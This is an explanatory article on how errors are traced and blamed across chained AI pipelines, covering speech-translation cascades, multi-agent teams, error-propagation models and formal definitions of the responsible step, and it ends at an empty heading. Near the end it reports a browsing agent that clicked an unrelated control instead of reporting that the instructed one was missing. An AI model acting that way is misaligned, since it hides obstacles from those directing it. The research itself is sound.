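# Attributing errors and assigning blame in chained pipelines of AI models

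## What a chain of AI models is, and what it means to trace an error in one

In a chain of AI models, or pipeline, the output of one model becomes the input of the next. Each model is called a component. Whatever one component passes to the next, such as a transcript, an English sentence, a plan or a set of numbers, is called an intermediate representation. Users often see only the final output and mistake the chain for a single system.

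When a chain's final output is wrong, the fault may lie in the last component, in an earlier one, in several at once, or in information lost between components. Error attribution means trying to find the component or step whose fault explains the wrong result. Engineers need it to decide what to repair, while auditors and injured customers want to know who should answer for the failure. People often use the word "blame" for both the technical fault and the responsibility for it.

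### Three examples

In speech translation, a cascade is a chain in which a speech recogniser transcribes audio in the speaker's own language and a separate model translates the transcript. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, a survey by Sperber and Paulik (2020), traces cascades back to the late 1980s. In the basic version, the translation model receives only the recogniser's single best guess at the words, so the speaker's tone of voice is lost. The survey gives the example "this is my niece, Lucy". Depending on the intonation, the speaker is either introducing Lucy or telling Lucy who somebody else is, and the two readings need different Japanese sentences, so the translation can be wrong even if the recogniser gets every word right.

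Translation between two less common languages often runs through a third, called the pivot language, which is usually English. One system translates from the source language into English and another from English into the target. Pivoting is used because parallel text, meaning collections of sentences paired with their translations, is scarce. *A Comprehensive Survey of Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) explains that most pairs of languages have little or none, but two such languages are likely to share parallel text with some third language. Translating through English can lose information. For example, Czech and Polish past-tense verbs mark the speaker's gender, but the English "washed" does not. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) uses this case to show how a Czech narrator's gender can be lost in the Polish translation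 unless the model producing it also receives the Czech original.

The newest chains consist of agents, which are language models that act in steps, use tools and exchange messages. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) describes a typical team. A planner receives the user's question and breaks it into tasks. A researcher receives one self-contained assignment and returns findings, evidence and a statement of confidence. A verifier receives the proposed answer, the original task and the supporting reports, and returns a verdict. An orchestrator agent reads all the reports and decides which agent to call next.

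Unlike a speech cascade, such a team has no length fixed in advance. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) separates workflows, in which the designer sets the number of model calls, from orchestrator and planner designs, in which a language model determines it during the run. The same researcher agent may therefore act once in one run and ten times in another. Agents also differ in what information they receive. In the experimental set-up of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a reviewer with access to the full record identifies an obstacle, such as a missing approval. A separate model call then chooses an action based on a summary, plan or note, without the full policy record. If the note omits the missing approval, the model call that chooses the action has no information about it.

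### Why engineers build chains, and the alternative

The availability of training data is probably the most important reason. A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and a translation model learns from texts paired with translations. Both are plentiful for the larger languages. Recordings paired directly with translations are much scarcer. The supply has grown since Sperber and Paulik wrote, but *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) still lists that scarcity among the limits on systems that do without a transcript.

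The parts of a chain can also be replaced. *SpeechT* (2025) notes that developers can tune the recogniser and the translation model separately, and can swap in a translation model that specialises in law or medicine. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, add that independent teams can work on different components, that a component can be reused in another product, and that the division lets designers build in what they know about the task. A system that captions photographs, for instance, can use one model to detect objects, another to write plausible sentences about them and a third to pick the best sentence. Kästner and colleagues also point out that this division is optional. Programmers have to split a large conventional program because no human can hold all of it in mind, but a learning algorithm has no such limit.

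People can also read a chain's intermediate outputs, such as a transcript or a research note, compare them with the original and correct them. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) bases a troubleshooting method on this. In a repair experiment, people correct one component's output by hand, and the rest of the chain runs again on the corrected version. The method requires components with clearly defined inputs and outputs that a human reader can understand.

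Chaining also has disadvantages. Papi and colleagues list the delay and expense of running two models in sequence, the loss of tone and emphasis in the transcript, and error propagation, in which one component's error passes into the work of later ones. A later component may enlarge the error, leave it unchanged, or repair it.

An end-to-end system, also called a direct system, uses one model that learns to go from the first input to the final output with no required intermediate step. The rules in IWSLT's *Offline ST track* (2026), part of a long-running evaluation campaign for speech translation, define the term more strictly. An end-to-end entry may not use an intermediate discrete representation, such as a transcript, and its developers must have trained every part used during translation on the whole task. Without a transcript, the system doesn't commit early to a wrong word, but an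 auditor also has no intermediate text to read, only the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers.

Sperber and Paulik treat the plain cascade and the pure direct model as the ends of a range. Systems in between pass on a lattice (a compact record of many candidate transcripts) or the recogniser's internal numbers instead of its words. Some recent single models can also work like a chain. *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. When translating from Irish to Chinese, such a model may first produce an English version in that reasoning, and so run a pivot chain that no engineer designed.

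### Three questions about one failed run

"Where did it go wrong?" can mean at least three things: how much error each component adds, which correction would have changed the outcome, or who is answerable for the result. A small invented example shows how much the answers can differ.

A British-owned heating firm in Cologne keeps its calendar in English and takes bookings by telephone. A speech recogniser transcribes the caller's German, a translation model turns it into English, and a booking agent enters the visit in the calendar. A customer asks for a visit at 2.30 the next afternoon, saying "Guten Tag, hier ist Frau Meyer aus der Lindenstraße, bitte kommen Sie morgen um halb drei." The recogniser writes "Maier" for "Meyer", "an" for "aus" and "Windenstraße" for "Lindenstraße", and drops "bitte" (please). The translation model renders "halb drei" word for word as "half three", which means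 3.30 in British usage. The booking agent finds the customer by her telephone number, so the errors in her name and street do no harm, but it enters the visit for 3.30. The engineer arrives an hour late and finds nobody at home.

The maker of the translation model had warned buyers that clock times need to be confirmed, and had supplied a function that reads the time back to the caller. The firm had switched this function off to keep calls short.

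The recogniser made the most errors. It got four of sixteen words wrong, while the translation model got one phrase wrong and the booking agent made no errors, handling its input as any British reader would have. But fixing the recogniser would not correct the booking, because the translation model would still receive "halb drei" and translate it as "half three". Changing only the translation, to "half past two", would put the visit in the calendar at the right time, even with all four transcription errors left in place. The firm is the obvious candidate to answer to Frau Meyer, because it had the warning and disabled the safeguard, but how far that excuses the model's maker is a matter for contract and liability law.

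The error would have been harder to sort out if the recogniser had also written "vier" (four) for "drei". A correct translation of "halb vier" is half past three, so repairing the translation model alone would still have sent the engineer at the wrong time. Repairing the recogniser alone would have produced "half three" again. Only making both repairs would have sent the engineer at the right time. Nushi and colleagues use the term entanglement for cases like this, where the effect of fixing one component depends on the state of another. In such a run, there may be no single faulty component.

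Most research on agents addresses the question about corrections. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call a mistake a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failed run into a success. They recognise that a run may contain several mistakes, not all of them fatal, and if more than one is decisive, they pick the earliest. In the first version of the telephone call, the booking agent could also have prevented the failure by asking whether the caller meant half past two or half past three, but the translation error came first, so their rule selects it. They call the agent that made the decisive error the "failure-responsible agent". Their definition considers only what a correction would have done, not warnings, contracts or disabled safeguards, so it does not determine who is answerable, even though the term suggests that it does.

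In conventional software the three answers differ less. Kästner and colleagues compare the photograph-captioning system with a program for tax returns, in which one module computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the return. Each module's output is either right or wrong for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income module is at fault, and repairing it can never make the finished return less correct. This is possible because the program has a specification, a statement of what each module must produce for every valid input. Learned components have no specification. People disagree about what counts as a good caption or a good translation, and buyers of a model expect some wrong outputs from the start. A wrong output alone is therefore weak evidence that the maker of a learned component failed in a duty.

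### How researchers measure the errors

A speech recogniser's word error rate is the number of words it substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said. The transcript of Frau Meyer's call has three substitutions and one omission for sixteen spoken words, a rate of 25 per cent. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100 per cent for a very bad transcript. Every word has the same weight, so dropping "bitte" raises the rate as much as getting the hour wrong would have.

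BLEU scores translations by their overlap with human ones. In the original version, from Papineni, Roukos and colleagues' *BLEU* (2002), a program calculates what share of the translation's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a human reference translation. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. Repeating a word more often than the reference does earns no extra credit, so a translation consisting of "the" seven times scores two sevenths on single words if the reference contains "the" twice. Scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100. Papineni and colleagues intended the measure for whole test sets, since a good translation of a single sentence can score badly just because its wording differs from the reference.

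Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) tried to get past that dependence on wording in *COMET* by training a model on human judgements of translation quality. The model converts the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and uses these to predict the judgement a person would give. A good paraphrase can therefore score well, but the model makes errors of its own. Papi and colleagues use related measures that need no reference translation. All these translation scores are normally averages over many sentences, so a mistake like "half three" barely affects them.

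For teams of agents, tracing an error usually means reading the log of what each agent produced in a failed run and naming the agent and the step at fault. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the named agent matches the one that human annotators chose, and step-level accuracy is the same share for the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent-level accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times in a run and a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. A random guess is also more likely to be right about the agent. In a log of thirty steps by three agents, it names the right agent one time in three and the right step one time in thirty.

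Some studies also report step-level accuracy with tolerance. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) counts a prediction as correct if it falls within a fixed number of steps of the annotated one. With a tolerance of two, step 12 is counted as correct when the annotators chose step 14, even if a different agent was acting at step 12. The annotators' label serves as the truth in all of these scores, and it usually rests on their judgement of how the run would have gone if that one step had been right.

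## Theory: how errors accumulate along a chain, and when their source cannot be recovered

The simplest theory of error in a chain multiplies the components' success rates. If each component is right 95% of the time, two are both right in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of runs. Three are all right in 86% of runs, ten in 60% and twenty in 36%. If each of n components is right with probability p, they are all right with probability pⁿ.

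This product rule assumes that every component keeps the same accuracy whatever came before it, that errors are independent, that no component repairs an earlier error, and that any single error ruins the final output. The last assumption fails for Frau Meyer's telephone call, where four transcription errors did no harm.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to the successive steps of one language model and solves it for length. The chance of a flawless run falls to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy per step. That chance stays above one half for 13 steps at 95% accuracy, 68 steps at 99%, and 692 steps at 99.9%. A seemingly trivial improvement in one component can therefore matter a great deal in a long chain.

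### Errors that coincide

A difficult input can cause several components to err in the same run. When errors coincide in this way, more runs are free of them. With three components that are each right 95% of the time, 95% of runs are error-free if the errors always coincide and 85% if they never do. For ten components the range is 50% to 95%, and for twenty it is 0% to 95%. An engineer can therefore predict little about a long chain from its components' separate accuracies without also knowing how their errors overlap.

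Overlap raises the share of flawless runs, but it is harmful where one component is there to catch another's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study two models that judge the same false claims. If the models wrongly accept a share p₁ and p₂ of them, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept a false claim at the rate

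p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, independent errors would let 0.5% of the false claims past both. At a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between models' text answers, the rate is 2.1%. The maximum is 5%, when the less accurate model shares every mistake the more accurate one makes.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that taking the checker from a different model family did little to reduce shared errors. They used probes, which are small classifiers that derive a verdict on a claim from a model's internal states. With one type of probe, pairing across families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was slightly higher across families. The share ranged from 0.5% to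 29% across individual pairs, so the checker's accuracy probably matters more than its family.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined a leaderboard of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even if they came from different companies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, adds that correlations between pairs understate how often all the models in a pool fail together.

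All of these studies compare models doing the same job. They are relevant to a verifier that rechecks a researcher's answer, but much less so to a speech recogniser and a translation model, because the two could fail for unrelated reasons.

### Chains that repair errors

Suppose that a stage spoils a correct input with probability h and repairs a wrong one with probability r. If a share p of the inputs is correct, the share of correct outputs is

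p(next) = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r.

If h is 0.05, r is 0.2 and all the inputs are correct, the first stage has nothing to repair and leaves 95% correct. The second stage keeps 95% of those correct (90.25% of the total) and repairs a fifth of the 5% that were wrong (1% of the total), so 91.25% are correct after it. The third keeps 86.69% correct and repairs 1.75%, which brings the total to 88.44%.

The decline slows because each stage has fewer correct inputs to spoil and more wrong ones to repair. It stops when stages spoil as many inputs as they repair, at p = r/(r + h), which here is 0.2/0.25, or 80%. Each stage closes a quarter of the remaining distance to that level.

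| Stages | Correct without repair (r = 0) | Correct with repair (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 80.1% |

Without repair, the recursion reduces to the product rule, and accuracy falls toward zero as the chain grows. With even a little repair, accuracy levels off above zero, at a value that depends on the ratio of r to h. When h is 0.05, accuracy settles at 50% if r is also 0.05 and at 17% if r is 0.01. Shared blind spots lower r, because a stage that would have made the same mistake is unlikely to correct it.

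Long-run accuracy doesn't depend on the starting point, so a chain whose first input is always wrong also climbs to 80%. In a ten-stage chain with these rates, a run ends correctly 81.5% of the time if its first stage was right and 74% of the time if that stage was wrong. A first-stage error that an auditor finds in the log of a failed run therefore made only a modest difference on average, lowering the chance of a correct result by 7.5 percentage points.

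Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same recursion for a single model that answers a question and then reconsiders its answer several times. They estimated the two rates from one round and used them to predict the accuracy of later rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy over five rounds, with eight models and eight datasets. When they artificially changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value.

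That is good evidence for the equation in a favourable setting, where constant rates are plausible because the same model repeats the same task with only the previous answer as input. The stages of a real chain do different work and have different rates. The recursion still applies stage by stage, but accuracy has no common level to settle at. Final accuracy must lie between the last stage's r and its 1 − h.

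Repair is common in practice, at least within single agents. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, annotated 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents operating websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate ranged from 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks to 66% for the best of three other models on desktop tasks. These rates include recovery at any later point in the run, so they can't be used directly as the per-stage r.

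### Whether the error rate stays constant

Sinha and colleagues used the product rule as an illustration and then tested its first assumption. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models had near-perfect accuracy on the first step. Yet by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

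Some decline would follow from the product rule, but accuracy on individual turns fell too. Inherited errors can't explain that fall, because Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

The drop in accuracy over successive turns could have come from the growing length of the input or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen proportion of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct record, accuracy was below its initial level, which suggests that length contributes to the drop. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when its input contains its own past errors. In very large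 models, the effect of length nearly disappeared, but self-conditioning remained.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier total was wrong. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without such reasoning. The task is artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests.

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness in ten models. They put a wrong answer to a question in the conversation, as either the user's suggestion or the model's earlier reply, and asked the question again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 38% worse in mathematics and 40% worse in coding. The drop grew as the mistake was repeated. Gemini could reason before answering in these tests, so reasoning may not fully protect a model when the error concerns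 the question it is answering. Training on conversations with deliberately inserted errors improved performance in such conditions by 43–60% over ordinary training of the same type.

This suggests a trade-off in how much one component of a chain passes to the next. A full record of earlier work may raise h, because the mistakes in it make further mistakes more likely. A shorter record avoids this but may lower r, because it gives the next component less evidence with which to detect an error.

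Researchers have also tried to infer the error rate from how agents' success declines as tasks get longer, with length measured by the time a human would need. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next minute of human working time. He dropped the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded him. Hamilton fitted a curve in which the hazard rate can rise or fall, and found that it fell for every model.

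*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve of the kind Hamilton and others fitted is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The average failure rate falls from 10.5% at the first step to 3% after ten steps, even though the rate within each task stays constant. The average falls because most of the hard runs have failed by then, and nearly nine in ten of the surviving runs are easy ones.

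Zhao then measured the steps directly, using chains of 24 or 48 small sums in which each sum used the result of the one before. The first 24 sums were the same in both versions. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. In a repeat with new examples, steps 19 to 24 failed 1.8% of the time in the short version and 13.4% in the long one. The main cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the shared steps in the longer task.

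So a step's error rate can depend on the task around it, and a component's accuracy when tested alone may not hold inside a chain. This can be a reason to use chains. *LEAD* (2026), which also finds that accuracy falls over long sequences of simple steps, concludes that models need the work split into parts to execute it stably.

### Information lost between components

A chain can also fail without any component making a mistake. Japanese has separate words for an older brother (*ani*) and a younger one (*otōto*), and so does Chinese (*gēge* and *dìdi*). English normally uses "brother" for both. Suppose a Japanese text is equally likely to mention an older or a younger brother, and a chain translates it into Chinese through English. The first component writes "brother", which is correct. The second must pick one of the Chinese words, and either is a correct translation of "brother". Without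 other context, it will pick the wrong one half the time.

Information theory measures the loss in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely options, so the Japanese word removes one bit of uncertainty about which brother the speaker means. The mutual information between two variables, written I(X;Y), is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Here X is the brother the speaker means and Y is the English word. Since Y is "brother" in both cases, knowing it doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and I(X;Y) is zero.

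Later processing cannot recover the lost information, because of the data processing inequality. *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) gives the inequality as I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) when Z depends on X only through Y. If Z is the Chinese word, I(X;Z) is also zero, however good the second translation model is. The narrator's gender in the Czech example is lost in the same way.

The condition "only through Y" is essential. The bit survives if the first component writes "older brother", or if the second also receives the Japanese original. Context can also preserve it, for instance if the English text later says that the brother was born first. Some of the repair in the recursion works this way. A booking agent can correct a misspelt street because it has the customer's telephone number and a database, both outside the transcript.

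Each extra stage in a chain can lose information but not add it. This doesn't imply that a chain must perform worse than a direct system, because the same inequality applies to direct systems. Inside a single neural network, each layer processes the output of earlier layers, so the final layer cannot contain more information about the input than the input supplied.

The lost information may also be irrelevant to the task. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines a task's "acoustic surplus" as I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), where A is the audio, T is the transcript and Y here is the answer the system should give. The surplus should be close to zero for sorting spoken news stories by topic, because the words are enough, but it may be considerable for detecting sarcasm, as it was for the sentence about Lucy.

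More fundamentally, mutual information counts everything an observer with unlimited computing power could extract, and no real component has unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The encrypted text in principle contains all the information in the original, but a language model that reads only ordinary text cannot use it. Decrypting the text before it reaches the model does not increase the mutual information, but it lets the model answer questions about the message.

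Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information as the amount by which an input improves the best prediction that a permitted set of methods can make. If a model can only guess the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question from the encrypted text, but always answers correctly from the decrypted text, decryption has raised usable information from zero to one bit. Measured this way, processing can add information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about what models with limited computing power can learn from data.

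A speech recogniser may help a translation model in the way decryption helps in this example. It discards the tone of voice but turns sound into words that the translation model can use. It takes experiments to tell whether the gain outweighs the loss, and the answer can differ between tasks.

### Why the final output may not identify the source

Suppose a chain of two components, with no repair, produces a wrong final output 10% of the time. The first component may cause all the errors, the second may cause all of them, or each may err independently 5.1% of the time, since 0.949 × 0.949 is 0.90. Any pair of error rates e₁ and e₂ with (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) = 0.9 fits equally well.

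The ambiguity is worse when later components can repair earlier errors. If the first component is wrong 40% of the time, and the second repairs three quarters of those errors and adds none of its own, the final error rate is again 10%. An engineer who knew only the final rate could not tell this poor first component from a perfect one.

Collecting more final outputs does not help. A million runs would measure the figure of 10% more precisely, but the same pairs would still fit it. Running each input several times also shows whether the same inputs fail every time or all of them fail occasionally, but either component could produce either pattern. Zhao proves a similar limit for long tasks. If success rates only fall as tasks get longer, a theory in which the early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks can always reproduce the final results exactly, even when the theory is false,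 as it is in the experiment with the sums.

Single runs have the same problem. Suppose the only surviving record of Frau Meyer's call is the calendar entry for 3.30, and she insists she asked for half past two. The recogniser may have correctly written "halb drei", which the translation model turned into "half three". Or it may have misheard her and written "halb vier", which the translation model correctly turned into "half past three". Both lead to the same entry, so we can't tell from it which model made the error.

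Three things would help to break the tie:

- the intermediate output;
- a standard for judging whether that output is correct;
- the ability to change it and run the rest of the chain again.

In the telephone example, the transcript alone is almost enough to locate the error, because anyone who knows what Frau Meyer said can check it. For the chain with a 10% error rate, suppose the log of 1,000 runs contains 51 wrong intermediate outputs, and 49 of the other 949 runs go wrong afterwards. If none of the wrong intermediate outputs is repaired, each component errs about 5% of the time. Billa used transcripts this way to examine errors that a cascade shared with an end-to-end model built on the same language model. When the task was to sort news stories by topic, 81% of the shared errors occurred despite a correct transcription, so those errors arose in the classification.

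The standard for judging a component's output is harder to supply. "Brother" is faultless English, but it is inadequate for a Chinese translator, and if the translator's needs are the standard, the first component is at fault. The log cannot show which standard applies, because that depends on what the component was supposed to do, and its maker and the builder of the chain may never have agreed on that.

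Using another model as the judge brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check that needs no answer key. They ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. In their illustration, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also accept the true one. The check detects those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where both models accept only the false claim.

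Even with a reliable standard, a log shows only that an error was present, not that it did any harm. In Billa's test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, 66% of the shared errors came with a flawed transcript. Some of those flaws surely mattered, since losing a single "not" can reverse a review, but others may have been harmless, such as "Maier" for "Meyer". Correcting the transcript and rerunning the classifier would show which flaws mattered, unless the errors are entangled, so that one repair has no effect without another.

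To show what causes errors, an intervention has to change one thing at a time. Zhao gave the model the true result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task. The failure rate within each block of six steps dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the level of a short task. But the restart also shortened the lists in the prompt and removed the model's earlier reasoning from its input, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes lowered the failure rate.

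## Formal definitions of the responsible step

To identify the step responsible for a failure, an investigator has to compare the failed run with hypothetical runs in which some component acted differently. Current definitions differ in which hypothetical runs they use, so an investigator can identify different steps and agents from the same log depending on the definition.

An invented example shows this. A user asks a team of agents for a company's 2024 revenue in dollars.

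1. The orchestrator assigns the question to a researcher.
2. The researcher opens the company's accounts, which are in euros, and copies the figure for 2023.
3. An analyst converts the figure into dollars.
4. A writer puts it into a sentence.
5. A checker, whose instructions are to compare the answer with the accounts, approves it without noticing the wrong year, and the answer goes to the user.

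### The earliest decisive error and the earliest inevitable step

The decisive error of Zhang and colleagues has a precise form. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, keep the earlier steps and adjust the later ones. If τ(t) is the resulting run, the responsible step is

t* = min{t : Z(τ(t)) = 0}.

If step 2 had used the 2024 figure, the answer would have been right. A rejection at step 5 would also have led to the right answer, provided the team then corrected the figure. Both mistakes are therefore decisive. The formula selects the earlier one, so the researcher is the responsible agent.

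*Seeing the Whole Elephant* instead looks for the point at which failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min{t : every feasible continuation of steps 1 to t fails}.

After steps 2, 3 and 4, the run could still succeed, because the checker had the accounts and might have caught the mistake. The checker's approval at step 5 removes the last chance, so the checker is the responsible agent. The paper likewise holds the verifier responsible in a run where another agent invents a fact and the verifier fails to catch it two steps later.

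If the two definitions agree on which later steps are possible, the earliest decisive error can never come after the earliest inevitable step. This is because the earliest decisive error is the first mistake whose correction could have saved the run, and the earliest inevitable step is the last point at which a different action could have saved it.

The earliest decisive error is useful for finding where wrong information enters a chain. Correcting it also avoids wasted work by later components. The earliest inevitable step is more useful for finding safeguards that failed or deciding where a human should review the work, but it can hide a poor component. If a capable checker follows the researcher, every wrong figure that reaches the user is attributed to the checker, even if the researcher gets half its figures wrong.

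The word "feasible" also needs a precise meaning, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so there is a tiny chance that the writer at step 4 would produce the right figure by accident. If such accidents count, failure is hardly ever inevitable before the last step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* avoids this by counting an error as recoverable while a later component has the explicit job of catching it. The verdict then depends on the checker's instructions. If the checker had been told only to correct the grammar, failure would have been inevitable from step 2, and the researcher would be responsible, even though the run's outputs were exactly the same.

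The formula also gives a strange result for impossible tasks. If the company never published its 2024 revenue, every continuation from the start fails, so step 1 counts as the responsible step, even though nothing the orchestrator did made a difference. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, no step is responsible in that case, which seems better.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with four successive plans, each of which went wrong in its own way. The earliest decisive error would lie in the first attempt, but the earliest inevitable step would lie in the last, because each new plan was another chance to succeed. During the second attempt, the orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Ma and colleagues consider both agents at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution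 in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may also disagree about what a correct run would have looked like, for instance about whether an agent should have searched the web before writing code.

Even people who adopt the decisive-error definition may not apply it as written. In their guidelines, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to choose the agent with the most serious mistake when several agents made one. An annotator who thought the checker's mistake was worse than the researcher's would pick step 5, even though the formula gives step 2.

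*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind. Claude, a language model, read 88 of the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues had collected and marked the origin of each failure, meaning the earliest step at which the run deviated in a way that led to it. In 37 of the runs, the origin came before the step that the human annotators had labelled decisive. The paper notes that the two labels mark different things. Still, if correcting the origin would have saved the run, the formula should give a step at least that early.

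### What happens after the correction

In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the steps after a correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". This adjustment matters when a run contains two independent faults. For example, the same team might have no checker, so that step 5 only sends the answer to the user. The researcher again takes the wrong year at step 2, and the analyst uses an out-of-date exchange rate at step 3.

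If correcting step 2 also guarantees a correct step 3, the new run succeeds and step 2 is decisive. If the analyst uses the old rate again, the new run has the right year but the wrong amount, and fails. Correcting step 3 alone fails too, because the year is still wrong. No single correction then makes the run succeed, so no error is decisive.

Guaranteeing that later steps are correct also makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, even if it is harmless, because correcting it makes the rest of the run flawless. In Frau Meyer's telephone call, the decisive step would be the recogniser's transcript, because of errors such as "Maier", rather than the translation "half three". Zhang and colleagues surely did not intend this, since they distinguish fatal mistakes from others.

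It makes more sense to let later components respond to the corrected step as they normally would. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition this way, although its method has a language model judge what would have happened instead of rerunning the system. When several repairs each seem sufficient, its added rules favour the step that introduced the error over steps that only passed it on.

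*ReCast* (2026) defines a decisive error by correcting a step and re-executing the run from there, and it also selects the earliest such error. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for each step and gives the step a responsibility score of 1 if at least one of them leads to success. Several steps in a run can therefore score 1.

With re-execution, the answer depends partly on chance. Suppose the analyst uses the old exchange rate in nine reruns out of ten. A rerun with the correct year then has a 10% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 41% in five reruns and 88% in twenty, so whether step 2 counts as responsible depends on how many times the engineer tries. One success shows that a correction can save the run, but no number of failures can prove that it never would. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds that changing one step often changes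 later prompts, tool results and coordination between agents, so repeated tests may point to different steps.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) accounts for randomness in the pipeline. The method has the same model choose again at one step, rather than supplying a correct action, then reruns everything after it many times and measures the change in how often the run ends badly. An irrelevant early step can appear important in this test because the later steps are also rerun and may turn out differently. The method therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again has a statistically detectable effect. This resembles the earliest inevitable step.

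*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) compares this rule with another on an artificial four-step chain. Steps 1 and 3 do not affect the outcome. Step 2 retrieves 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the values from steps 2 and 4. In one run both values were 1, so the outcome was 1.

Resampling step 2, and then step 4 given the new result, lowers the average outcome by 0.5. Resampling step 1 also lowers it by 0.5, because step 2 is then resampled too. Mahale separates the two effects by reusing the original run's random numbers for all later steps, which leaves the effect of step 2 at 0.5 and reduces that of step 1 to zero. Holding step 4 at its original value instead gives step 2 an effect of 0.25, because it removes the influence that step 2 has through step 4.

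In 60 runs of the chain, Shah's rule selected step 4 every time. The rule that picks the step with the largest effect under reused randomness selected step 2 in 52 of them. Mahale treats neither as wrong, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, and the largest-effect rule finds the step whose own action made the difference. Reusing the random numbers can also miss a step's influence. In the roughly one run in ten where step 4 reverses the value, the outcome is one half whatever step 2 retrieves, so the method gives step 2 an effect of exactly zero.

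### Dividing responsibility between faults

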